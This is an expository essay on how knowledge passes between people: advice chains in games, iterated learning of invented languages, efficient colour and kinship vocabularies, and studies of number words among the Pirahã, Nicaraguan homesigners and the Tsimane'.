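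Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average lone player, after roughly the same number of lives. A few sentences could therefore replace most of what a continuing player would have remembered. In some chains, one player finished a game and the next failed at the first level, but the message still reached the player after that, who often regained all the lost progress.

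The chains did not go beyond what an individual could learn, so they do not meet Boyd and Richerson's stricter definition of cumulative culture. The experiment also does not show that the improvement required language, because no group passed on its knowledge in another way, such as through recordings of play. Tessler and colleagues add that an editable message is itself a kind of ratchet, since knowledge stays in it unless someone removes it. People who had to write a new message from memory might have lost more.

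In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of advice more directly. Each of the 120 people in their final sample played five games from a similar set of ten. Forty learned from play alone, forty also read advice from an earlier human player, and forty also read advice from a computer model. Human advice cut the median number of attempts players needed from 4 to 2.25.

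A single sentence can tell players facts that they would otherwise lose several lives discovering. In four of the games, people and computer players who had read a warning about a danger died 37 to 67 per cent less often. In a game called *relational*, where the player makes new objects by pushing others together, those who knew this was possible found the essential combinations 43 to 83 per cent faster.

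Advice helped least in games that depend on fast reactions and precise control. In one of these, *plaqueAttack*, players defend their bases against attackers and can revive allies. Those who had read about reviving allies learned to do it 43 to 62 per cent faster, but advice did little to improve people's overall performance in this game, because knowing what to do didn't make them quick enough to do it.

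### How advice can replace experience

Colas and colleagues also built a computer model of a learner who combines advice with experience. It treats both as evidence about the rules of the game:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory of the game, a complete set of rules for what each object does and how the player wins or loses. E is what has happened to the learner so far, and L is the advice. The left-hand side is the probability that a theory is true, given E and L. The ∝ means that the learner calculates the right-hand side for every theory it is considering, then scales the results to add up to 1.

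P(T) is the prior, which favours theories with fewer rules. P(E | T) is the probability of the learner's experience if the theory is true. Since each theory is a small computer program, the model can estimate this by running the theory as a game, making the same move from the same position 20 times and counting how often the observed event occurs. P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed the theory would have written this advice. To estimate it, Colas and colleagues gave a language model a description of the theory, asked it to advise a future player and calculated how likely it was to write this advice.

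Suppose there are only two theories, that yellow blocks kill the player or that they are harmless, and both are equally likely at the start. A previous player who knew that yellow kills would write "avoid yellow" with probability 0.3, since there are other things to mention. A player who thought yellow was harmless would write it with probability only 0.01. The learner reads "avoid yellow" before playing, so there is no experience to include yet.

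The product is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the theory that yellow kills and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the theory that it is harmless. The probability that yellow kills is therefore 0.15/0.155, or about 97 per cent. A learner without advice would have had to touch a yellow block to find out, perhaps losing one of the two lives that players had in Tessler's games.

How far a mention of yellow shifts the learner's belief depends on the ratio of 0.3 to 0.01, not on the size of either number. A speaker who rarely mentions a danger can still be convincing if speakers almost never mention it when it isn't there. Silence is much weaker evidence. If the message leaves yellow out, the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.99, and the learner's belief that yellow kills falls only from 50 to about 41 per cent.

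Even with just five kinds of object, a real game has more than 10²⁰ possible theories, far too many to compare them all. The model therefore keeps 20 candidates at once and changes them one rule at a time. It uses the advice both to judge the candidates and to suggest new ones. When Colas and colleagues had the model use advice only to judge candidates, it learned more slowly, though still faster than it did without advice.

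With human advice, the model's median number of attempts fell from 2.5 to 1.25. Messages that helped people also tended to help the model, but the correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.24. This fits the idea that people weigh advice against experience, but is far from proving it. People could also use remarks that were of little use to the model, such as a comparison of an orange block to the Terminator or a suggestion to take time and look for safe patterns.

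### When the advice is wrong

About 11 per cent of the human messages contained an error. Some errors are easy to discover. One player advised others to push blue blocks into orange ones when they should have pushed them into yellow ones. Anyone who follows this advice will soon notice that it doesn't work.

A false warning is harder to correct, because people who obey it never test it. In the game with George, someone wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person who read this never touched one in the first three attempts, and neither did the computer model given the same message. Other players touched green blocks about five times on average over the same period.

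The formula shows why such an error can last. If the yellow blocks are harmless but the previous player wrote "avoid yellow" by mistake, the learner is now 97 per cent sure that yellow kills and stays away from it. For anything that happens elsewhere in the game, P(E | T) is the same under both theories, so the belief remains at 97 per cent. A single harmless touch would disprove the theory that yellow always kills, but the advice gives the learner a good reason not to touch it.

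More distrustful learners would fare better here. Suppose they thought that people who believed yellow was harmless would still write "avoid yellow" with a probability of 0.1, perhaps by confusing two colours. The same message would then make them only 75 per cent sure, and they might risk touching yellow when they had a life to spare. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot judge how reliable an adviser is, whereas people compare what others tell them with what they already believe. But distrust can also be dangerous. Manioc eaters who tested each warning for themselves would feel well for years before the poison harmed them.

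Advice can also mislead by being incomplete. Destroying the attackers and winning back damaged bases are both good ways to survive in *plaqueAttack*. When Colas and colleagues had copies of their model play the game in chains, each leaving a message for the next, later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones. They suggest that a message about one strategy discouraged the next player from looking for the other. Derex and colleagues saw something similar in people, who explored less because they had inherited a theory of the wheel.

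### When telling works better than showing

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared written advice with demonstration, which neither of these game studies did. In its game, a learner had eight seconds to collect objects worth plus or minus one point. There were eight kinds of object, each blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Only the teacher could see their values. After each round, the teacher either sent the learner a written message or replayed the round while the learner watched.

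A simple rule might make all blue objects good, while a complex one might make only solid pink and hollow blue objects good. Sumers and colleagues later asked the learners for the value of each kind of object. Learners who had received messages knew more of the values than those who had watched demonstrations, and their advantage was larger for complex rules. Those who had watched demonstrations tended to infer a rule simpler than the real one.

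Each of the eight kinds can be good or bad, which gives 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. A demonstration that shows whether five of the kinds are good or bad still leaves 2³, or 8, rules that fit. The learner has to guess among them, and people tend to guess the simplest. A teacher who writes "solid pink and hollow blue" specifies exactly one of the 256 rules.

This works only if the teacher can name the features that matter. In a second experiment, Sumers and colleagues hid the colours, shapes and fillings from some of the teachers, who could still see where the good objects were. Those who used language could only describe particular objects, for instance by their position on the screen. Their pupils learned much less about the harder rule, and even with the simple rule they scored fewer points than pupils who had watched demonstrations. Demonstrations worked as well as before, because the teachers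 mostly collected as many points as they could and their pupils could still see the features.

In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) measured this effect in an earlier version of the game, where objects were worth between −10 and 10 depending on their colour and shape. People who played without a teacher scored 59 on average. Pupils taught by demonstration averaged 98 when the teacher shared their view and 105 when the teacher did not. Pupils taught by written messages averaged 100 with a shared view, but only 59 when the teacher could not see colours and shapes, the same as with no teaching. A message such as "top left corner is the best" was true but useless in the next round, when the objects were somewhere else.

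Writers are often in a better position than those teachers. The author of a mushroom guide can't see the wood the reader is in, but knows which colours and shapes matter and has names for them. Written instruction should therefore work well for features that writer and reader can both name, and badly for those the writer could teach only by pointing to a particular case.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is hard to pass on in words even when teacher and learner see the same thing. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise a friend's face among thousands, for example, but can't explain how in enough detail for a stranger to pick out the same person.

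Scientists also depend on tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found that none had succeeded from published articles alone. The successful builders had been in contact with people who had already made one work. The articles were written by experts for experts, so a lack of training doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

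Know-how can be missing from a text for different reasons, and more writing would fill only some of the gaps. An author may leave out a detail because it seems obvious or because nobody has noticed that it matters. In either case, someone could add it once they realised it was missing. Similarly, the late tutors in Morgan's chains no longer mentioned the angle of the core, even though it is easy to describe.

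A learner can understand exactly where to strike and still miss, because physical control takes practice. In Lombao's experiment, the expert removed about 1.6 times as much material per blow as the speech group, even though the group had learned most of the method. The group still needed practice, as did the players of *plaqueAttack*. A better explanation might have told them what to practise, but they would still have had to practise it.

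Many skills combine details that someone could write down with control that takes practice, and the division between the two can change. Once toolmakers have a name for the platform angle, a teacher can point it out to beginners, who would otherwise have to discover it through hundreds of failed blows. Beginners still need to practice, but they can now practice knowing which differences between blows matter.

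## How vocabularies come to hold useful categories

A name for the platform angle helps a teacher only if the language already has one. People invent some names deliberately, but learners also change a language unintentionally by forgetting words, mixing them up or stretching them to new cases. Over many generations, these changes can turn a list of arbitrary labels into a system of categories. Researchers have watched this happen with invented languages in the laboratory.

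### Invented languages in transmission chains

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked people to learn an "alien" language with a written word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. At the start of a chain, each word was a random string of two to four syllables that gave no clue to its meaning.

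The first participant studied the words for 14 of the 27 pictures, then typed a word for every picture. Those answers became the language for the next person, who again studied only about half of it, and so on for ten people. The participants were trying to reproduce the language rather than improve it. Nobody guessed that their answers would go to someone else, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures.

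No one can guess a random word for a picture they have never seen, so the early participants made many mistakes and reused words from other pictures. By the tenth generation, the four chains had only 2, 4, 4 and 5 words left, but the reuse was systematic. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape.

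Someone who studies half of that language can work out the rest. Kirby and colleagues measured copying errors by counting the letter changes needed to turn one person's words into the previous person's, scaled from 0 to 1. The average error fell by 0.75 between the start and end of the chains. Some participants late in the chains reproduced all 27 answers of the person before them.

Colour distinctions eventually disappeared in all four chains. One participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens". Kirby and colleagues suggest that people expect words to refer to shapes more than to colours, so colour was the easiest distinction to lose.

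*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a simpler experiment that shows how much memory contributes. Chains of people copied an abstract drawing. The drawings became simpler over the generations when people drew from memory. If people could look at the drawing they were copying, the drawings still changed but stayed as complex as before.

### Why communication matters

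The *tuge* language is easy to learn, though a language with a single word for everything would be the easiest. But its five words are not much use for telling someone which picture to pick. If all 27 pictures are equally likely, a listener who knows the words will choose correctly only about 19 per cent of the time (5 in 27).

In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues therefore penalised ambiguity. If a participant had used the same word for several pictures, the next person saw it with only one of them, chosen at random. Participants did not know this and had the same task as before. The languages again became easier to learn, but this time they kept between 12 and 23 words. In one chain, most words had a part for colour, a part for shape and a part for movement. In a compositional language like this, the parts of an expression and the way they combine determine its meaning, so a learner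 needs only nine parts to name all 27 pictures.

Removing ambiguous words is an artificial substitute for communication, and it doesn't always have the same effect. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, used triangles that varied continuously, so the pictures had no ready-made features such as "red" or "bouncing". Learners still sorted them into categories over the generations. Structure within words emerged when people used the languages to communicate, but removing ambiguous words did not produce compositional structure.

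In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015), two participants learned the same words for three shapes, each in four textures, then took turns naming a picture so that the other could pick it out. The next pair learned the words one of them had used. Over the generations, the words came to have one part for shape and another for texture.

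When the same two people kept playing, with no new learners, the language hardly changed. They already had a different word for every picture and had practiced enough to remember them all. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* reports that a larger replication by Beckner and colleagues also found that compositional structure developed when languages had to be both learnable and unambiguous.

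The participants already spoke compositional languages, but copying that familiar pattern can't fully explain the results, because similar people produced ambiguous languages in one experiment and compositional ones in another. Kirby and colleagues also simulated learners who had no native language, only a general preference for simple systems, and got the same three outcomes: learning alone produced a single word for everything, communication alone produced unrelated words, and the two together produced compositional languages. A preference for simplicity is therefore enough to produce these outcomes, though the participants' own languages may still have influenced the experimental results.

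Something similar has happened outside the laboratory in Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after schools brought them together, and later groups of children learned it from earlier ones. Kirby compares its development with an experiment in which hearing adults used gestures to describe a moving ball. At first, people nearly always showed how the ball moved and where it went in a single gesture. After several generations, some chains of learners used separate gestures for the two, as the second and third groups of Nicaraguan signers did. A separate sign for rolling can describe a ball on any path, so it is more abstract than a gesture for one event.

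### Where a long chain ends up

If every learner pushes a language towards what is easy to learn, the result should eventually depend more on the learners than on the starting language. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a precise version of this in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Their learners share a prior over possible languages and update it by Bayes' rule when they hear someone speak, much as the learners in the model by Colas and colleagues weighed advice. Each learner then picks a language at random using the updated probabilities, so someone who thinks a language is 70 per cent likely adopts it 70 per cent of the time. As each learner learns from the one before, the chance that a learner far along the chain speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first person spoke.

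Suppose there are two possible languages. In A, *gavagai* means rabbits and hares, and in B it means only rabbits. Learners slightly favour A, with a prior of 0.6. Each learner sees the previous speaker react to one animal, which is equally likely to be a rabbit or a hare. Speakers follow their own language 95 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time they say the word when they shouldn't or omit it when they should.

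A rabbit gives the learner no information, because both languages use the word for it, so the probability of A stays at 0.6. If the speaker says *gavagai* on seeing a hare, the probability of A rises to (0.95 × 0.6)/(0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4), or 0.97. If the speaker sees a hare and says nothing, the probability falls to (0.05 × 0.6)/(0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4), or 0.07.

Someone who learns from a speaker of B has a 0.5 chance of seeing a rabbit, a 0.475 chance of seeing a hare without the word and a 0.025 chance of seeing a hare with it. The chance of adopting A is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.475 × 0.07 + 0.025 × 0.97, or about 0.36. By the same calculation, someone who learns from a speaker of A has a 0.24 chance of adopting B. The table shows the chance that each later learner speaks A.

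| Learner | If the first speaker used A | If the first speaker used B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 76% | 36% |
| 2nd | 66% | 50% |
| 3rd | 63% | 56% |
| 4th | 61% | 58% |
| 5th | 60% | 59% |

Both columns approach the prior of 60 per cent. If 60 of 100 chains are at A, about 14 of them (24 per cent) switch to B in the next generation, and about 14 of the other 40 (36 per cent) switch to A. The proportions then stay the same even though individual chains keep changing.

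The general proof takes one line:

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

Here *h* is a language, *d* is what a learner might hear, and each sum runs over every possible *d*. Suppose the current speakers' languages already follow the prior. The left-hand side is then the chance that the next learner adopts *h*, and Bayes' rule turns it into the middle expression. The probabilities of everything a speaker of *h* might say add up to 1, which leaves P(h). So once a chain reaches the prior, it stays there. A chain can reach the prior only if learners can move between languages. If A and B had nothing in common and speakers never made mistakes, a chain would keep its first language forever.

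Kalish (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the prediction with people who learned how one quantity depends on another, and found that the chains converged on what learners tend to expect. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the same theory to language models trained on their own output. It summarises the human result as a shift to rising straight lines within four generations, whatever relationship people started with.

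The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable language. In the *gavagai* example, everyone who sees a rabbit then picks A, and learners pick B only when a speaker sees a hare and says nothing. The chance of switching from B to A rises to 0.525, and from A to B it falls to 0.025. The chain settles at 0.525/(0.525 + 0.025), or 95 per cent A. Any prior between 0.5 and 0.95 gives the same result, so a slight preference can produce a nearly universal feature.

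Kirby concludes that a feature found in every language need not reflect a strong inborn constraint. The prior need not be inborn at all, because Griffiths and Kalish define it to include anything that makes a language easier to learn, such as memory limits or knowledge of other subjects. Their proof leaves out communication, since no learner in the model drops a word because a listener misunderstood it.

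### Simplicity and informativeness in real languages

The experiments suggest that a vocabulary has to be simple enough to learn and informative enough to use. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* links this trade-off to Charles Kemp and Terry Regier's research on the words of existing languages. In *Kinship Categories Across Languages Reflect General Communicative Principles* (2012), they compared the kinship terms of nearly 500 languages.

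They measured complexity by how many rules it takes to define a language's terms, such as the rule that a grandmother is the mother of a parent. They measured informativeness by how much uncertainty a term leaves about which relative the speaker means. English *uncle* can refer to a mother's brother or a father's brother. If both are equally likely, the listener lacks one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Some languages avoid this ambiguity with two separate terms, but learners then have another definition to remember.

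Whether the extra term is worthwhile depends on how often people need it. If 2 per cent of remarks about relatives concern uncles, separate terms save the listener 0.02 bits per remark on average. If children inherit from their mother's brother and people mention uncles ten times as often, the terms save 0.2 bits per remark and take no more effort to learn.

Kemp and Regier found that real kinship systems come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. Few of the alternatives they considered did better on one without doing worse on the other. But many different systems are equally efficient, which helps explain why languages vary. Kemp and Regier used English and German texts to estimate how often people mention each relative, so their result doesn't show that each language suits the needs of its speakers.

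Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues applied a similar idea to colour in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018). They proposed that languages name colours in a way that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(M;W) − βI(W;U)

U is the colour the listener has to identify, and W is the word. M is the speaker's meaning, the colour as the speaker has it in mind. It is slightly blurred, so Zaslavsky and colleagues represent it as probabilities spread over similar colours. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(M;W) is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how much detail about the speaker's meaning goes into the choice of word. I(W;U) is how much the listener learns about the colour from the word. β sets how much added complexity is worth accepting to give the listener one more bit of information.

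The table compares three vocabularies for an imaginary world with two similar reds and two similar blues, all equally common. A speaker who has seen one of these colours is 75 per cent sure which of the two similar shades it was, and never confuses red with blue. Lower totals are better.

| Vocabulary | I(M;W) | I(W;U) | Total if β = 2 | Total if β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all colours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
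| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 | −5.13 |

Compared with a single word for every shade, separate words for red and blue add one bit of complexity and give the listener one bit of information. Naming each shade adds another bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of information, because the speaker is often unsure which shade they saw. Of these three vocabularies, the one with just "red" and "blue" is best if β is between 1 and about 5.3, and the one with a word for each shade is best above that.

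Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the theory on English and 110 languages from the World Color Survey, which recorded how people in mostly non-industrial societies name 330 colour samples. The languages came close to the theoretical optimum, and small differences in β accounted for much of the variation between them. The theory also predicts that categories have blurred edges, where speakers name some colours inconsistently, as they did in the survey.

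These results are good evidence that vocabularies are efficient but weaker evidence of how they became so. Zaslavsky and colleagues also used the naming data to estimate how often people talk about each colour, so they did not measure communicative need independently. Neither study followed a language while its speakers' needs changed. Chain experiments help fill this gap by showing that learners and listeners can improve a vocabulary without planning to.

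### How much of a vocabulary is discovery

Lupyan et al. argue that vocabularies are "products of collective intelligence", even though words may seem to follow divisions in nature. Everyone who learns a language has to learn the categories behind its common words, and can then combine them in new ways. Someone who knows "seven" and "generation" can understand "seven generations" without having counted any.

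The case is strongest for words like "seven". A group of seven things doesn't look like a different kind of group from a group of eight, so people had to invent the category. The triangle experiment also supports Lupyan et al., because learners created their own categories in a continuous range.

It is less clear that ordinary colour words and animal names are discoveries in this sense. The colour theory takes the perceived similarity between colours as given and derives efficient categories from it. In the example with four shades, "red" and "blue" make a good vocabulary largely because speakers confuse the two reds with each other but never with a blue. A child who perceived the same similarities would probably group the shades correctly without hearing either word. Rabbits also resemble one another in shape, movement and diet, so a child could notice the category without having a name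 for it, though language may settle whether it includes hares.

Categories that recur in many languages may therefore reflect eyesight or the structure of the world more than the accumulated work of earlier speakers. But this is not certain, because a chain of learners can greatly magnify a slight preference, so a category could be nearly universal even if most people would not form it alone. To find out how much a word contributes, researchers have to compare people who know it with people who don't.

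Calling words discoveries can also make a vocabulary seem more reliable than it is. Participants in the 2008 chains lost the colour distinction because it was hard to remember and no listener needed it, not because they discovered that colour was useless. The same can happen to a useful distinction if too few people use it. Vocabularies can preserve mistakes too. In the eighteenth century, chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning materials released. Students who learned the word acquired a real insight, that burning and rusting belong together, along with the idea of a substance that didn't exist.

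The distinctions a vocabulary leaves out also depend on who uses it. Kirby and colleagues argue that the balance between learning and communication varies with social circumstances. Two people who speak mostly to each other can keep dozens of unrelated names, while a community with many newcomers needs words that are easier to learn. Specialists often need distinctions that would only burden everyone else. People can still express an idea that has no word of its own, as when an English speaker says "my mother's brother." But a child who hears only "uncle" gets no hint from the word that a mother's brother and a father's brother might have different duties.

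## How learned words change what people can think

A child who learns the word "seven" can tell other people how many sheep she saw. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about whether she can now also think something she couldn't before.

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, believed that children first use speech with other people, later talk aloud to themselves while they solve problems, and eventually talk to themselves silently. The philosopher Andy Clark compares words to tools such as a notepad, because a word gives people something simple and stable to hold on to while they think about something complicated. The philosopher Daniel Dennett likened learning a language to installing software on the brain. Heyes compares reading other people's minds to reading print, a skill that nobody is born with. The psychologist Dedre Gentner thinks human intelligence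 depends on an ability to see analogies, and that words for relations make this ability much stronger.

Fedorenko and colleagues, who are sceptical that language shapes thought, point out that claims of this kind vary in strength. Language might make a kind of thinking possible, or only make it faster and more accurate. It might help while a child is learning to think, or every time an adult thinks. Watumull takes a strong position in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, claiming that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. No experiment can test a claim about all thought at once, but number is a good place to start because some people have no words for it.

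### Number words and the Pirahã

People seem to have two ways of handling quantity that need no words (Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow 2013, following the psychologist Susan Carey). One keeps exact track of up to three objects, and the other gives a rough sense of larger amounts. Neither is enough to tell seven from eight reliably. Researchers disagree about where the exact numbers beyond three come from. *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (Spelke 2017) explains that Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman think these numbers are a product of cognitive evolution, while Carey and others think children need language to acquire them.

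The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, don't even have a word for "one". Frank, Everett and colleagues showed this in *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008) by asking people how many spools of thread they could see. When the experimenters started with one spool and added more, everyone called the single spool *hói*. When they started with ten and took spools away, people used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few".

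The same researchers asked 14 adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools. Nine of the 14 also did the last task in the table.

| How the experimenter presented the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an even row, in view | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| In a row with irregular gaps, in view | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| In a row pointing away from the participant, in view | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| In a row, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 (43%) |
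| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The errors look like those of people estimating. For the hidden row, the spread of people's answers (the standard deviation) was about 15 per cent of the number of spools. If estimates follow a bell curve with that spread, centred on the right number, rounding them to the nearest whole number gives the right answer about 60 per cent of the time for four spools, 37 per cent for seven and 26 per cent for ten.

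The third row of the table complicates the common summary that the Pirahã can match what they see but not what they have to remember, because those spools stayed in view. To match them, someone has to keep track of which spools already have a balloon, by counting or by marking their place with a finger or their eyes. Frank and colleagues suggest that the Pirahã had neither number words nor any practice with the other methods. Practice at keeping a tally might therefore have helped as much as learning number words.

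Frank and colleagues conclude that number words don't create the idea of an exact quantity. The participants matched the even rows almost perfectly, which someone with only a rough sense of amounts would not have done. A person can do that task, though, by putting one balloon next to each spool, without thinking of the total. The participants evidently understood that one extra balloon would spoil the match, but the experiment provides no evidence that they had a concept of nine.

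Even the near-perfect score is disputed. In 2004, Peter Gordon found that Pirahã men made mistakes with evenly spaced rows too. Frank and colleagues suspect that the batteries he used rolled about on an uneven surface. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* reports that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene did not believe the new result, and that Spelke suggested the experiment might have been biased. A review of three studies of the Pirahã, *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, gives language a "fundamental role" in recognising exact quantities above three.

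Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) found in *Language as a Cognitive Technology* that when English speakers are unable to count, they match quantities as the Pirahã do. Number words help people while they are using them, but a lifetime of using them had apparently not sharpened the English speakers' underlying sense of quantity.

### Growing up without a count list

The Pirahã may also have little reason to care about exact totals. *Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011) therefore studied people who had no number words but lived in a society that routinely uses exact numbers. The participants were four deaf adults in Nicaragua who could not hear Spanish and had never had the chance to learn a sign language. They communicated with family and friends using their own gestures, known as homesigns. All four had jobs and could tell which of two banknotes was worth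 more. Three did better than chance on every money task, including comparisons such as nine 10-unit coins against a 100-unit note.

When money was not involved, the homesigners struggled with any number above three. One retold a story about ten sheep while holding up nine fingers. When asked to match sets of objects or knocks on the fist, they were right 93 per cent of the time for sets of one to three, but only 33 per cent for larger ones. On the larger sets, four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school scored 91 per cent and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94 per cent, so neither deafness nor a lack of schooling can explain the homesigners' results.

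Spaepen and colleagues also tested whether the homesigners knew that a large set has an exact number. An experimenter put between 3 and 20 objects in a box and held up fingers to show how many there were. She then stirred the objects, left them alone, doubled them, or took one out and sometimes put it back. The homesigners repeated her original gesture 97 per cent of the time when the number had stayed the same, and never when it had changed. They understood that removing one object leaves a different number, but had no reliable way to work out the new number.

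They also made limited use of the methods they had. They sometimes kept track of visible objects on their fingers, but not when counting knocks, where it would have helped most. Nor did they lay their poker chips beside the experimenter's, as the Pirahã had done with balloons. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that they may not have realised that pairing two sets one to one guarantees they are equal in number.

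The homesigners lacked a whole language, not just number words, so the missing number words might not explain their difficulties. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided this problem by studying 30 adults among the Tsimane', farmers and foragers in Bolivia. According to The Psychologist, the Tsimane' language has a full set of number words, but some adults know only a few of them. Pitt and colleagues gave each person a matching task and estimated the number at which that person switched from exact matching to approximation. That number was no higher than the person could count.

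The study by Pitt and colleagues is the best evidence that number words matter, because everyone in it spoke the same language. A general lack of interest or schooling would make people worse at the task, but it doesn't readily explain why they lose precision at the point where their number words end. Pitt and colleagues call their evidence "unambiguous", which is too strong, because someone who rarely needs exact numbers may learn few words for them and also match quantities less carefully.

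The symbols do not have to be words. Gibson told Medical Xpress (2022) that people could use their fingers, as long as they have "some kind of independent representation of the numbers". A written "9" or the beads on an abacus could also work. People learn each of these inventions from one another, so the number studies give culture a central role whether or not its symbols are spoken.

*Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that learning a first language late impairs how deaf and hard-of-hearing children represent even small quantities. But according to Carey's theory, people can track small quantities without language, and earlier studies found this ability in babies, homesigners and even fish. If the result holds up, a lack of number words cannot explain all the effects of learning a first language late.

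### Tokens for "same" and "different"

David Premack taught chimpanzees, including one called Sarah, to use pieces of plastic as words. Trained and untrained chimpanzees could both match an apple with an apple, but only the trained ones could match two apples with two bottles instead of with a cork and a spoon. The second task is harder because a pair of apples looks nothing like a pair of bottles. The pairs share only a relation, "same", between the two items in each.

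Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, found that three chimpanzees with no language training could match relations as well as Sarah, although Premack's result had seemed to show that language makes relational thinking possible. The experimenters didn't reward correct choices more than wrong ones, so the chimpanzees could not have learned the answers during the test. All three had, however, used tokens in earlier experiments. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the ability depends on experience with arbitrary tokens that consistently go with abstract relations, rather than on language itself.

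Clark uses the chimpanzees to explain how a label could extend thinking. If a chimpanzee has learned to link pairs of identical things with a blue token, two apples bring the token to mind, and so do two bottles. The chimpanzee then only has to notice that both pairs call up the same token, rather than compare one relation with another. This is as easy as matching an apple with an apple.

Tokens may be only one way to solve the problem, though. Roger Thompson and Joël Fagot later trained 29 baboons on a similar task. The baboons saw two shapes that were either identical or different, then chose between two new pairs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*, Fagot and Thompson concluded that animals can perceive analogies without language. But the baboons had to be taught the task, so tokens may still make such comparisons much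 easier.

Gentner found that words can have a similar effect on young children. In one kind of task, an adult might hide a sticker under the largest of her three pots, and the child has to look under the largest of his own three. If the child's middle pot looks exactly like the adult's largest, he may wrongly choose it. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that children can succeed on some tasks like this when someone calls the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby".

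The child can already see which pot is bigger, but the names draw his attention to relative size. They also remind him that a daddy is larger than a baby in any family, so some of the benefit may come from what he already knows about families. A new word with no such associations would be a stricter test of what a label contributes.

### Categories with easy names

Adults can see the difference between two shades without having names for them, but names may help them use the difference. In 2020, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan had people learn categories based on colours or shapes that were either easy or hard to name in English. People learned the categories more easily when the features were easy to name, even though the categories had the same structure.

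Suppose someone guesses that all the red pictures belong to group A. She can use the single word "red" to remember that guess when she looks at the next picture. If the colour that matters is a greyish purple with no common name, she has to remember the shade itself and may confuse it with a similar one. Names could also help her work out which features to test.

But languages tend to name colours that people can easily tell apart, so a nameable colour might be easier to learn about even for someone who has no word for it. Experimenters can rule this out by teaching people the same things with and without names. Lupyan et al. report that named categories are easier to learn even when the experience is otherwise the same. They also point out that people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can have trouble seeing what cherries and bricks have in common. To notice that both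 are red, someone has to ignore their differences, and Lupyan et al. think this ability underlies much of abstract reasoning.

Fedorenko and colleagues question whether such effects involve language. They cite a study by Yael Benn and colleagues, which found that the brain's language areas are not active when people sort objects into categories. They also argue that experimenters can't always tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the language system or from something else. For instance, repeating words aloud to block inner speech might also take up attention that people need for the task. They accept that words can make some tasks easier, but reject the claim that any kind of thinking depends on words.

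### The evidence from the brain

Their argument starts from the prediction that if a kind of thinking uses language, the parts of the brain that process language should be active during it, and people who have lost those parts should no longer be able to think that way.

To find these areas, researchers scan people while they read or listen to sentences, then while they see or hear something similar that has no meaning. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up the language network, mostly in the left temporal and frontal lobes. They respond to speech, writing and signing, and are active both when people produce language and when they understand it. They respond more to real words than to made-up ones, and more to sentences than to lists of words. This suggests that they handle both meaning and grammar, so thinking that relied on either should activate them.

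According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language network shows little activity when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or consider what someone else believes. Arithmetic, logic and code activate a set of areas called the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task. Thinking about other people's minds activates a different network.

A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the person needs it for the task. In one experiment, Anna Ivanova and colleagues found that the language network responded to pictures of events, though less than to sentences describing them. Yet people with severe aphasia understood the pictures as well as everyone else. From the scans alone, we might have concluded that people need language to make sense of what they see.

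Other patients provide more direct evidence. Rosemary Varley and colleagues found that people with severe grammar problems from brain damage did as well as healthy people on a range of numerical tasks. Ian Apperly and colleagues found that a man with similar damage could work out what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Fedorenko and colleagues also cite people with severe aphasia who can plan and find their way around.

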